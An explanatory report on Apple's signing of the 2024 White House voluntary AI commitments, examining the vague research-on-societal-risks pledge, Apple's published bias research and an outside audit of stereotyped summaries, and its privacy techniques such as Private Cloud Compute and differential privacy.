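# Apple's White House pledge to prioritize research on AI's societal risks

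## What Apple signed in July 2024

Between July 2023 and July 2024, President Joe Biden's White House obtained eight voluntary commitments about artificial intelligence from 16 companies. They range from testing models before release to watermarking AI-generated images. Apple was the last to accept them, on 26 July 2024. The seventh commitment is to prioritize research on the societal risks of AI. It covers privacy, discrimination and harmful bias, which means systematic differences in how a model treats or describes people of different groups.

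Apple has published research on bias and privacy, but it does not appear ever to have reported publicly on what it does to keep the pledge. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the main outside assessment, scored all 16 companies on public evidence up to the end of 2024. Apple came last overall, with 13.3%, but its 50% on commitment seven, the research pledge, was close to the average of 55%. The study did not establish whether the pledge changed anything Apple did. This is hard to tell, partly because Apple promised so little that an outsider could check.

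### How Apple came to sign

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the commitments first, in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, published in July 2023, called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". In September the White House described them as a bridge to government action. Biden's executive order on AI followed in October 2023 and built on the commitments.

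Apple stayed out of both rounds, but at its 2024 annual meeting, 37.5% of shareholders backed a proposal for a transparency report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines it had. Rathbones, an investor that voted for the proposal, gives that figure in its case study *Apple*. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, promised at the meeting to disclose more later that year about its generative AI plans.

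Apple (2024) announced Apple Intelligence, a set of generative AI features for the iPhone, iPad and Mac, on 10 June 2024. The features rewrite and summarize text, sort notifications, generate images and extend Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Siri can also pass a question to OpenAI's ChatGPT if the user agrees.

Apple built the features on a family of foundation models, large models that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. Apple (2024) described two of them in a technical overview that month. One is a language model with about 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), small enough to run on the device. The other is a larger language model that runs on Apple's servers through Private Cloud Compute, a system designed so that Apple does not keep user data and cannot read it. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Gunter, Wang and colleagues,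 2024) gave a fuller account on 29 July, three days after the signing. Apple described a second generation of both models in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), and in 2026 it introduced a third generation, made up of five models that it built with Google.

Apple signed less than seven weeks after it announced its first big generative AI product, and before any customer had the finished version. The White House (2024) mentioned the signature in one sentence of a long fact sheet about progress on the executive order. Neither the fact sheet nor the coverage from the time by Bloomberg, Engadget, TechTarget and Tech Brew quotes Apple, and no other statement by Apple on why it signed has come to light.

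The only explanations come from people outside Apple. In Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant*, Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser for AI, called the signature "a natural outgrowth" of the June launch, though he had a reason to present it as a success for the program. Engadget's *Apple agrees to stick by Biden administration's voluntary AI safeguards* guessed, without offering evidence, that Apple might be hoping to ward off regulatory scrutiny. Both explanations fit the timing, and they are compatible.

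Apple has stayed quiet about the commitments since signing them. Wang and colleagues listed the companies that had released material on the commitments or otherwise discussed their related conduct: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Apple is not on the list. In 2025, a shareholder proposal asked for an annual report on the risks of unethical or improper use of data in AI. Apple's board recommended voting against it because, according to AppleInsider, Apple "already provides all the information requested regarding Apple's AI data privacy practices".

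Apple had also announced its own aims in the same areas before it signed. Its June 2024 overview lists four "Responsible AI principles". One commits the company to avoid "perpetuating stereotypes and systemic biases", and another to protect privacy and not train its foundation models on users' private data. In 2026 Apple repeated the principles almost word for word and did not mention the White House. A later Apple paper on bias could therefore follow from the principles, the pledge, or neither, and nothing Apple has published shows which.

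### What commitment seven asks for

The commitment consists of a title and two sentences. In the title, companies undertake to prioritize research on societal risks, "including on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination, and protecting privacy". In the first sentence they "recognize the importance" of keeping AI systems from spreading bias and from discriminating. In the second they "commit generally" to five things:

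- empowering trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse and harmful content
- advancing AI safety research
- advancing privacy
- protecting children
- working to manage the risks of AI proactively, so that people can enjoy its benefits

The pledge's title and body do not match well. Privacy appears in both. Bias appears in the title and in the sentence about what companies "recognize", but not in the list of things they commit to do. Child protection is on that list but not in the title. The only research on the list is "AI safety research", a phrase that some people in the field use for work on bias and others reserve for catastrophic risks.

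Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, which they called indicators, and stayed as close as they could to the original wording. Commitment seven has four indicators, which cover trust and safety teams, AI safety research, privacy and the protection of children. None of them directly covers bias or discrimination, so a company could in principle earn full marks on this commitment without publishing anything on bias, the first risk mentioned in the commitment's title.

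The White House also described the commitment in stronger terms. Its September 2023 fact sheet, written for the eight companies that joined that month, summarized the commitment and then added that "the companies commit to rolling out AI that mitigates" these dangers. That would be a promise about products, which a company could break while publishing excellent research. But the addition appears in neither version of the commitments themselves, and the White House did not repeat it when it announced Apple's signature. It is fair evidence that the administration hoped for such a promise, but weak evidence that Apple made one.

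Some of the other commitments are much more specific. Under commitment three, on protecting model weights (the parameters of a trained model), companies agree to limit access to staff whose jobs require it and to run a program for detecting insider threats. Under commitment four, they agree to offer bounties, contests or prizes to people who report weaknesses, or to add AI to their existing bounty programs. Under commitment six, they agree to publish a report on each significant new model within scope, including its effects on fairness and bias.

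Commitment seven contains no step of this kind. It sets no budget, number of staff or deadline, and it requires no report. Prioritizing research on bias means putting it ahead of something else, and the drafters did not say what. A company could say that it had kept the promise if it doubled its spending on fairness research, or if it spent exactly what it had spent the year before and thought that amount was already generous.

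Wang and colleagues picked out commitment seven as the clearest example of vague drafting in the set. They asked what would count as satisfactory progress on privacy or on protecting children, and came to doubt whether commitments this general mean much.

Loose wording has some merit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and aim at more than minimizing legal risk. A phone maker and a chatbot developer face different societal risks, and a fixed research quota would probably suit neither. This is a decent argument against prescribing the research, but not against asking companies to describe what they did. Wang and colleagues suggested a transparency report six months after signing, which would help show whether a company had changed its behavior because of the commitments. On that timetable, Apple's report would have been due in January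 2025.

### The scope clause, and which text Apple accepted

Both versions of the commitments include a clause that limits some of them to models above a certain level of power. The clause applies only "where commitments mention particular models". The commitments on testing, model weights, vulnerability reporting, watermarking and public reporting use phrases such as "models within scope" or "systems within scope". Commitment seven has no such phrase and refers to "AI systems" in general, so Apple cannot easily argue that its models are too small for the commitment to apply.

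This matters more for bias than for privacy. Bias is also a subject for testing in commitment one and for public reports in commitment six, but the scope clause restricts both. Of the three, only commitment seven covers bias in a company's AI regardless of model size.

The White House changed the scope clause for the second round of commitments in 2023, the *Voluntary AI Commitments* from September.

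| | July 2023 | September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject, in the opening lines | AI technology | generative AI (foundation) model technology |
| Models in scope | more powerful than the industry frontier, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples | more powerful than the company's own most advanced model |
| Differences between companies | no provision | responsibilities vary with a company's role in AI development |
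| Commitment seven | research on societal risks | identical wording |
| Duration | until regulations cover substantially the same issues | identical wording |

There is no record of which version Apple accepted. The White House announced only that Apple had "signed onto the voluntary commitments". Apple more likely accepted the September text, which was newer and had been used for the most recent group of companies. Wang and colleagues describe the change of scope in September but do not say which wording applied to Apple, and they treat the commitments as essentially the same for all 16 companies.

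The answer makes almost no difference for commitment seven, because its wording is identical in both versions. At most, a lawyer could argue from the opening lines of the September version that "AI systems" there means generative AI, which would exclude, for example, research on older kinds of face recognition.

Which text applies makes a large difference to the duty, under commitment six, to publish reports on fairness and bias. In June 2024 Apple tested its models against several competitors and reported that its server model compared favorably with GPT-3.5. It made no such claim about GPT-4, one of the models the July text used to mark the industry frontier, so Apple's first models would almost certainly have fallen outside the duty under that text. Under the September text, a new model only has to beat Apple's previous best, and the later ones do. Apple reported in 2026 that human graders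 preferred its new main server model on 64.7% of text prompts and the 2025 model on 8.7%. It is doubtful whether the 2024 models are covered even under the September text, because they may have been Apple's most advanced models on the day it signed.

### Legal standing up to December 2026

Apple's signature created no legal duty. Bloomberg (2024) reported that the guidelines were not enforceable and that the administration would have to take companies at their word. A year earlier, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, had noted that the White House had announced no method of holding companies accountable. Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that no one had set up a mechanism to monitor the commitments or to inform the public about them.

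Critics made the same point when Apple joined. In TechTarget's *Fears grow about big tech guiding U.S. AI policy*, Moshe Vardi, a professor of computational engineering at Rice University, called the commitments vague and said it would be laughable to regulate drug companies this way. Bruce Schneier of the Harvard Kennedy School objected that the leading AI companies were "making the rules". The White House did not really dispute the point about enforcement. Buchanan told Tech Brew that executive power had limits and that Congress would need to act.

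The companies "intend" to keep the commitments until regulations on largely the same subjects take effect. Engadget took this to mean a law passed by Congress. Congress has not passed one, so the pledge still stands on its own terms. The clause mentions neither Congress nor any country, so a company might try to argue that a state law or the European Union's AI Act had already released it. Apple is not known to have made that argument. State laws would be a weak basis for it, because state legislatures have concentrated on narrower matters such as chatbots and automated decisions, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

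President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's executive order after returning to office. Wang and colleagues note that this did not undo the commitments, which were separate promises by the companies. But the only pressure behind them ended with the Biden administration, which had said in 2023 that it would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, but not Apple, signed a newer voluntary accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the companies agreed to adopt internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and set up board committees to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and according to Duball he announced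 no means of enforcing it. The accord does not meet the condition for ending the 2023 commitments, because it is not a regulation and the steps reported from it do not include research on bias or privacy. Neither report describes it as a replacement for those commitments.

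## Apple's research on bias, and bias found in its products

Apple's researchers published on bias both before and after the company signed the White House commitments. Their main papers on language models test other developers' models. The most detailed public evidence about bias in Apple's own models is *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), an audit by the nonprofit AI Forensics. It found that when a text doesn't make clear whom a pronoun refers to, summaries by Apple's on-device model often attach "she" to a nurse and "he" to a surgeon. Two Apple employees had helped document the same fault in other language models in 2023.

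### Research before the pledge

In 2022 Apple published FORML, a training method that gives some examples more weight than others to balance fairness with accuracy. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek, Dockum and Sun, 2023) tested whether the new chatbots still relied on stereotypes about men's and women's jobs. Kotek and Sun worked at Apple, and Dockum at Swarthmore College.

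The test uses sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, such as "The surgeon phoned the nurse because she was late." Asked who was late, a model can answer the nurse, the surgeon, or that the sentence is ambiguous. Only the last answer is correct. Answering "the nurse" is weak evidence of stereotyping on its own, because a model might also give that answer if surgeons are more likely to phone late nurses than nurses are to phone late surgeons, or because "nurse" is the nearest noun.

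Kotek and colleagues therefore wrote each sentence in four versions, swapping the jobs and the pronoun. The table applies this scheme to the surgeon and the nurse and shows whom a model would pick under each way of choosing.

| Sentence | By context (the nurse has less power) | Always the object | Always the subject | By gender stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The surgeon phoned the nurse because she was late | nurse | nurse | surgeon | nurse |
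| The nurse phoned the surgeon because she was late | nurse | surgeon | nurse | nurse |
| The surgeon phoned the nurse because he was late | nurse | nurse | surgeon | surgeon |
| The nurse phoned the surgeon because he was late | nurse | surgeon | nurse | surgeon |

Replacing "she" with "he" in a sentence changes only the stereotype column. Kotek and colleagues classified jobs as stereotypically male or female using earlier surveys of English speakers instead of employment statistics, because they expected models trained on people's writing to pick up people's beliefs.

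The researchers wrote 15 sets of four sentences and tested each sentence three times on four publicly available models released in 2023, which they did not name. Apple had no public chatbot at the time. The models pointed out the pronoun's ambiguity in only 5% of their first answers. In the rest, they were on average 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female job when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male job when it was "he".

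When Kotek and colleagues added names, as in "Mary, the doctor, phoned John, the nurse", the models matched the pronoun to the right person 97% to 99% of the time, even when that contradicted the stereotype. The models relied on stereotypes only when the text didn't make clear whom the pronoun referred to.

The models' explanations were unreliable too. In two sentences that differed only in the pronoun, a model matched "he" to the professor and "she" to the teaching assistant. Its explanation each time was that the pronoun refers to the closest noun, which cannot be true in both sentences.

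Fifteen sets of sentences is a small sample, and Kotek and colleagues acknowledged that hidden filters might have altered some answers. They still concluded that companies should give bias special consideration before launching products built on language models. Apple announced such a product, Apple Intelligence, ten months later.

### Research since July 2024

Apple's later papers still mostly use pronoun tests, but they examine how bias arises, whether it persists when a developer adapts a model, and how to measure it. Much of the work comes from a small group, including Nivedha Sivakumar, Barry-John Theobald, Luca Zappella and Nicholas Apostoloff, who co-wrote three of the papers below.

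*Fairness Dynamics During Training*, a 2024 NeurIPS workshop paper by Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues, followed the open Pythia models through their training. It found that gender bias can emerge suddenly and does not always track the usual measures of performance. The Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters became better at predicting "male" than "female" as training went on, and it made more assumptions about gender than a much smaller Pythia model. Stopping its training early would have lowered its accuracy on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, by 1.7% and raised its fairness score by 92.5%. That tradeoff seems well worth making, but the result covers only one model and one kind of bias, and a single accuracy test may miss other drawbacks of stopping early.

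Apple researchers also studied whether bias in a trained model carries over when someone adapts it with a prompt. They tested models from the Mistral, Falcon and Llama families on a pronoun task. Bias before and after prompting correlated at 0.94 or higher, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The correlation stayed at 0.92 or above even when the prompts told the models to be fair or to be biased.

So a developer cannot count on a well-worded prompt to remove the pattern, though a prompt could still shrink every bias by the same proportion without changing the correlation. The result may also apply less well to Apple's own features, since Apple adapts its models by fine-tuning (further training on a particular task). Earlier studies of an older type of language model had found that bias in the original model had little effect on the fine-tuned one. *Bias after Prompting* returned to the subject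 in September 2025.

Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?*, argued that counting right and wrong answers misses some bias. In one of their sentences, a physician compliments a nurse on "her" thoroughness. Falcon-40B, an open model, gave a probability of 83.0% that "her" referred to the nurse and 1.7% that it referred to the physician. With "his" in place of "her", the figures were 38.6% and 37.1%. The model favored the correct answer both times, so a measure based on accuracy finds no bias, even though it barely did so with "his".

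Their measure gives each answer a score D, which runs from −1 for confidently wrong to 1 for confidently right. The fairness of a pair of sentences that differ only in the pronoun is then

U = 1 − ½ |D(her) − D(his)|

A pair treated exactly alike scores 1. In the nurse example, D is 0.897 for "her" and 0.000 for "his", so U is about 0.55.

The standard set of test sentences, WinoBias, had only 3,168 examples. Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write new ones and paid annotators to check them, which left 31,756. They tested ten open models from other developers. On sentences with a definite answer, Llama-3-70B was the most accurate, at 86.4%, with a fairness score of 0.784. Pythia-1B was the least accurate, at 64.5%, but had the best fairness score, 0.815. A weak model can look fair because its confidence is low for every group, so the researchers recommend judging fairness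 and accuracy together.

In August 2025, *Investigating Intersectional Bias in Large Language Models* (Khan, Sivakumar et al., 2025) extended the research beyond gender to intersectional bias, which affects people through a combination of traits, such as being both a woman and poor. The researchers took 1,575 WinoBias sentences, each with a male and a female pronoun, and added one of 25 descriptions, such as "young", "Black" or "disabled", to one or both of the people mentioned. Together with the unaltered sentences, which served as a baseline, this produced 245,700 prompts, which they named WinoIdentity.

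For each prompt, the study measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the right person minus the probability it gave to the wrong one. It then averaged this for each group and compared the highest and lowest averages. Across five open models, none of them Apple's, the widest gap was 0.40, from Mistral 7B when the descriptions were "rich" and "poor". Some of that gap is gender bias alone, because the same model showed a gap of 0.18 between male and female pronouns with no description. The gaps for age, nationality and religion were the smallest.

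Results were often worse when a sentence combined traits. When the right answer was "mechanic", Mistral's average confidence was −0.065 for female pronouns, −0.11 when the sentence also described the mechanic as transgender, and −0.24 when it described her as gay. A negative figure means the model leaned toward the wrong person. Khan and colleagues warned that such errors could lower the ranking of job applications that mention, for example, a society of Hispanic scientists. They did not test any hiring system, and they acknowledged that it is unclear how a gap in a metric leads to practical harm.

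Apple has also worked on reducing bias. PulseAugur, a research aggregator, lists an Apple paper on Direct Steering Optimization, a method for adjusting a model's decisions while it runs. Its example is a model that tells a visually impaired user which person in a room is the doctor. The method lets the user choose how much performance to give up for fairness.

Open models suit such experiments because others can repeat the work, and because some of the measurements need a model's internal probabilities or saved copies from different stages of its training. Apple has the same access to its own models, but no comparable results for them have come to light. It may have run the tests privately.

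### What Apple reports about its own models

Apple announced a principle on stereotypes in June 2024, but it does not specify what level of bias would count as a failure. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, the technical report from that July, describes how Apple applies its principles throughout development.

Apple said its safeguards for the 2026 models include a list of sensitive kinds of content, guardrail models for particular languages, and teams who try to provoke bad output. Native speakers refine the teams' work. Apple reported "significant progress" toward its principles but gave no figure for bias. Its human graders scored how well the models followed instructions, how truthful they were and how they presented their answers. If a summary wrongly said the nurse was late, a grader who noticed would mark it down for truthfulness, but an average score would not show whether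 such mistakes followed stereotypes.

Apple promised a technical report with further evaluations for the summer of 2026 but does not appear to have published one. In late October, Simon (2026) pointed out in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* that Apple had not published a model card (the developer's usual description of a model) for the larger of its two on-device models.

Google's part in Apple's new models may also affect their bias. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* quotes Amar Subramanya, an Apple vice president, who called them "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini". Distillation means training a model on the output of a stronger one, so biases in Gemini's output could pass into Apple's models, though Apple's own training could weaken those biases. There is no known published test of either effect.

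Notebookcheck's *Apple’s new Siri was explicitly commanded to prevent AI identity and bias* reported that Apple tells the new Siri it is software and has no gender, nationality or personal history. This widely shared instruction has little to do with bias, because it governs how Siri describes itself rather than how it treats people of different groups.

Politico reported in 2025 that Apple had changed its instructions on topics such as systemic racism for annotators, the workers who rate a model's answers. Apple denied changing its approach. These ratings can shape how a model behaves, so the change would matter if it happened, but it would not be evidence of how the finished models treat anyone.

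### The AI Forensics audit

Apple Intelligence summarizes notifications, messages and emails without users asking it to. Apple (2025) also gave app developers direct access to the on-device model through its Foundation Models framework. AI Forensics used the framework to build an app that fed its own test texts to the model and collected the summaries. It published the results on 12 February 2026.

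The researchers began with ethnicity. According to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, they wrote 200 fictional news stories in four versions each, with a white, Black, Hispanic or Asian protagonist. The model summarized every version ten times, which made 8,000 summaries. All the stories stated the protagonist's ethnicity, but the summaries kept it at different rates:

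- white: 53%
- Black: 64%
- Hispanic: 86%
- Asian: 89%

The model left out a person's ethnicity more often when the person was white, as if white were the default. This is strong evidence of unequal treatment because the researchers compared versions of the same stories.

A test on 200 real BBC headlines is weaker evidence. Summaries kept women's first names 80% of the time and men's 69%, and they more often used only the surname for men, a style that research links to higher status. But the headlines were about different people, and some of the men may have been better known by their surnames.

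The largest test closely resembles the one Kotek and colleagues used. AI Forensics built more than 70,000 short scenarios with two people in different jobs and a pronoun that could refer to either. A faithful summary would keep the ambiguity. In 77% of cases, the summary assigned the pronoun to one of the two people, and 67% of those assignments followed gender stereotypes, while random assignment would be expected to do so about half the time. Of all the summaries, about 52% made a stereotyped assignment, 25% made one that went against the stereotype, and 23% kept the ambiguity.

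This two-to-one skew is not directly comparable with the apparently larger one in the 2023 study. Kotek and colleagues asked who was late, which invites a model to choose someone, while a request for a summary does not require a choice.

The assignments closely followed the actual share of women in each American occupation, and AppleInsider suggested that the model was working from its training data. That may well explain the pattern, but it does not make the summaries accurate, because a reader cannot tell from the fact that most nurses are women whether the nurse or the surgeon in a particular message was late.

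AI Forensics also wrote 900 scenarios about other traits, including age, disability, nationality, religion and sexual orientation. In 15% of cases, Apple's model added a link that was not in the text, and 72% of these links followed stereotypes. In one scenario, one of two clients had tested positive and the text did not say which. The summary attributed the result to the gay client. In another, the summary said that the panelist of short stature was the one unfamiliar with the topic.

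The researchers also gave the same scenarios to Gemma3-1B, an open Google model about a third of the size. Its summaries contained an invented link 6% of the time, and 59% of those links followed stereotypes. Stereotyped inventions appeared in roughly 11% of the Apple model's summaries and 3.5% of Gemma's, so the Apple model's small size cannot by itself excuse its error rate. However, these figures do not show which model's summaries were more useful, and a model that copied more of the original would probably make fewer errors of this kind.

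AI Forensics acknowledged that it wrote the audit's texts to probe for bias, and that real notifications may be worded differently, with fewer ambiguous pronouns. AppleInsider considered this the biggest flaw in the research. Readers therefore cannot treat the 77% as the error rate on an ordinary phone, where the sender and the rest of the conversation often make clear who "she" is. The objection does not apply to the ethnicity test, which did not use ambiguous pronouns.

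A separate problem is that AI Forensics collected its summaries through the developer framework. Apple fine-tunes its models for particular features, including notification summaries, so the summaries on a lock screen could be more or less biased than those AI Forensics collected. Apple could settle this by running the same texts through the finished feature and publishing the results.

Neither The Decoder nor AppleInsider reports a reply from Apple. After the BBC complained in December 2024 about false summaries of its news, including one saying that the murder suspect Luigi Mangione had shot himself, Apple turned off summaries for news apps. It left them on for personal messages, where AI Forensics expects the same distortions, according to The Decoder. The audit predates the models Apple introduced in June 2026, and there is no known repeat of it on those models.

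## Apple's research on privacy

Apple's privacy research, unlike most of its papers on bias, deals largely with its own products. Its two main lines of research began before the White House pledge. By 2017, Apple was using differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. It announced Private Cloud Compute, its server system for AI requests, in June 2024, the month before it signed the pledge. Since then, it has published methods for searching photos and improving Apple Intelligence without collecting users' content, and has extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centers. Critics object mainly that Apple has not always disclosed how strong its protections are, and that it turned on a photo search feature without asking users.

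### Private Cloud Compute

A language model has to read a prompt to answer it. End-to-end encryption, which stops Apple from reading iMessages, would also stop a model on Apple's servers from reading the prompt. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system in which the server can read the prompt but Apple's staff cannot. When someone asks for an image that is too demanding for the phone to generate, the request goes through these steps:

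1. The phone builds a request from the prompt, the choice of model and the model's settings. The routing information attached to it does not identify the user.
2. Apple's load balancer, which cannot read the prompt, offers the phone a small set of servers. The phone checks each server's certificate and its attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software it is running. It rejects any server whose software does not match an entry in a public log.
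3. The phone encrypts the request so that only the chosen servers can open it. The request travels through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
4. A server decrypts the prompt, runs the model, returns the image and deletes the data. Every restart also wipes the server's storage by changing its encryption keys.

Apple guarantees that the system uses the data only to fulfill the request, keeps none of it afterward, and never makes it available to Apple, even to staff with administrative access. To support this guarantee, Apple left out the remote login and general logging tools that data centers normally depend on. Apple does collect some information about requests, which may include a request's approximate size, the feature that made it and how long it took, according to its privacy notice updated in September 2026.

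Cloud companies often promise not to keep data, but outsiders usually have no way to check. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, from October 2024, describes tools for checking Apple's own cloud system. Anyone can download the software for each release, compare it with the public log, and run it in a simulated server on a Mac. Apple also published the source code of some key components and offered up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. According to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), a researcher used the simulated server to find a flaw that compromised the system's privacy guarantees, and received $150,000.

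Researchers cannot inspect the physical machines in the same way, and an attestation is only as reliable as the hardware that produces it. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components during manufacturing, and an outside observer monitors later checks, but the public has to trust the result. Apple also allows itself up to 90 days to publish software after adding it to the log, so a phone could send data to a server whose software no outsider has yet examined.

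Apple commissions quarterly audits of how it sets up and protects the servers. The first audit covered the year to July 2025. The auditor gives no assurance about Apple's AI services themselves.

Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) calls the design exceptional and says the effort behind it exceeded that of most other cloud AI. It also points out that Apple still needs access to unencrypted data. Apple acknowledges this basic limitation, which means that an attacker with physical access and enough skill might extract data while a server is processing it. The design aims to make such attacks expensive and to prevent an attacker from steering a particular person's requests to a compromised server.

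### What changed with Google

In June 2026, when Apple introduced the models it had built with Google, it also announced that it would run the most demanding AI tasks on Nvidia chips in Google's data centers. This puts users' requests for those tasks on machines that Apple doesn't own, whereas building a model with Gemini technology does not in itself give Google any user's data.

Claims Journal's *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) quotes the response of Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief: "We use none of the models that Google deploys to its customers." He added that requests are never stored and that nobody else can see them.

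Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* makes the technical case for running the service in Google's data centers under the same privacy requirements but on different hardware. Apple uses chips it designed in its own data centers, while at Google it relies on security features in Intel, Nvidia and Google chips that are meant to shield the data from the data center's operator. Where a compromised component could leak user data, Apple requires proof from the hardware of at least two independent vendors. It also keeps a tamper-evident ledger of all the Google machines used for the service, and its devices accept only software that Apple has approved.

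Apple said the Google servers would gradually gain the full set of protections during a summer preview, so early testers may not have had all of them. It promised to publish all the software and to give researchers access to live servers in a research mode. Sullivan (2026) wrote in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* that the security of the data would rest largely on Apple's word until the company opened the arrangement to inspection.

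Christoffel (2026) reports in *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* that Apple asks permission before some features send data to Google's servers. MacDailyNews' *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (2026) adds that users can agree once or permanently, and that Google may not train its models on the data or retain it "long-term". Taken literally, that limit on retention is weaker than Apple's promise to keep nothing once it has returned the answer, though the wording may just be the outlet's loose paraphrase. The September privacy notice doesn't clear this up because it doesn't mention Google.

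### Differential privacy

Apple also wants to know how people use its products, for instance which emoji are popular, without learning what any one person does. Differential privacy makes this possible by adding random noise to the data. A procedure M satisfies it, with a privacy parameter ε (epsilon), if

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

for every set of possible results S and every two sets of data x and x′ that differ only in one person's data. In words, changing one person's data can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. In the local version, which Apple has used since the 2010s, each device adds the noise before it sends anything, so Apple never receives the true answer.

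The simplest local method is randomized response. Suppose Apple asks 10,000 phones whether their owners have used a certain emoji, and 3,000 of them have. Each phone gives the true answer with a probability of 75% and the opposite answer with a probability of 25%. On average, Apple will receive 2,250 yes answers from people who used the emoji and 1,750 from people who did not, or 4,000 in all. It knows the error rate, so it can work backward:

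(4,000 − 0.25 × 10,000) ÷ 0.5 = 3,000

A yes is three times as likely from someone who used the emoji as from someone who didn't, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. If Apple sees a yes from one phone, the probability that its owner used the emoji rises from 30% to 56%, so the owner can still plausibly deny using it. The estimate for the whole group will usually be within about 170 people of the true number. With only 100 phones, it could easily be off by 17, more than half of the 30 people Apple is trying to count, so the method suits a company with a huge number of users.

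Large values of ε give much less protection. The table shows what four values would mean for a single yes-or-no question of this kind, though the real systems are more complicated.

| ε | Largest ratio, e^ε | Chance that the phone answers truthfully | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 69% | Apple's figure for its 2024 photo search |
| 1.1 | 3 | 75% | the emoji example |
| 6 | 403 | 99.8% | outside estimate for macOS, 2017 |
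| 14 | 1.2 million | 99.9999% | outside estimate for iOS 10, 2017 |

The two high values come from a dispute that began well before the pledge. Apple had not disclosed its ε, so researchers at the University of Southern California, Indiana University and Tsinghua University reverse engineered its software. Their analysis of the Mac system is *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017), and 9to5Mac reported the estimates for both systems. In *Differential privacy at the end of the rainbow*, Francis attributes to theoreticians the rule of thumb that an ε below 1 is probably acceptable.

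Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, gave Wired an example of what an ε of 14 could mean. In it, a phone reports every day whether its owner has a one-in-a-million medical condition. After one report, an analyst could be about 50% sure that the owner has it, and after two, virtually certain. Privacy losses add up, so two reports with an ε of 14 allow a total of 28.

Apple strongly disputed the estimates. It told Wired that it adds different amounts of noise to different types of data, and that its protection was far stronger than the researchers had said. In December 2017 it published *Learning with privacy at scale*, about a system that covered hundreds of millions of users. Access Now, a digital rights group, welcomed Apple's statements that it stores no identifying data with the reports and doesn't try to link them to users. But it noted that Apple had not refuted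 the central finding that privacy loss, measured by ε, has no limit in the long run. Apple's safeguards reduce the practical risk, because separate reports are much less revealing if nobody can tell that they came from the same phone. But the safeguards depend on Apple continuing to behave well, which differential privacy is supposed to make unnecessary.

Researchers at Imperial College London later showed that someone could infer a user's preferred emoji skin tone and political leanings from data protected by Apple's method, according to Brogan in *Privacy gaps in Apple's data collection scheme revealed*.

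### Learning from emails without collecting them

In April 2025 Apple explained how it uses differential privacy to improve Apple Intelligence. One use is in Genmoji, a feature that draws an emoji from a written description. Apple randomly polls phones to check whether a particular fragment of a description has been used on them, and each phone returns a noisy answer. Apple sets the noise so that it can detect a term only after hundreds of people have used it, which keeps descriptions used by only one person hidden. Apple can learn that "dinosaur in a cowboy hat" is popular without learning who typed it.

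This doesn't work for email, because almost no two messages are alike. Apple instead uses a language model to write many synthetic messages, such as an invitation to play tennis tomorrow at 11:30, and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures features such as topic, language and length. It sends the embeddings to a small number of devices. Each device computes embeddings for a few of its owner's recent emails, which stay on the device, then finds the closest synthetic embedding and returns a noisy vote for it.

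Apple adds up the votes to learn which synthetic messages most resemble real mail. If the tennis invitation gets many votes, Apple can create variants about soccer or other sports and hold another round of voting. It then uses the messages with the most votes to train or test features such as email summaries.

Only people who have agreed to share analytics with Apple take part. Apple gives no ε for either method, so outsiders cannot compare them with the disputed 2017 system. The phrase "hundreds of people" usefully describes the result but does not indicate how much a single noisy vote could reveal. Voting also favors common kinds of email, so the synthetic messages may represent unusual emails poorly and improve Apple's summaries of them less.

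### Federated learning and homomorphic encryption

Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting the training data. A server sends the current model to many devices. Each device adjusts the model using its own data and returns only the adjustments, which the server averages into a new version. The adjustments can reveal something about the data behind them, so private federated learning adds noise. In 2024, Apple listed this method among the techniques it uses to learn from its devices. *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation for Fine-Tuning LLMs on Resource-Constrained Mobile Devices*, a more recent paper by Congzheng Song and Xinyu Tang, addresses a practical obstacle, the limited memory of phones. Apple (2026) included the paper in a workshop on privacy.

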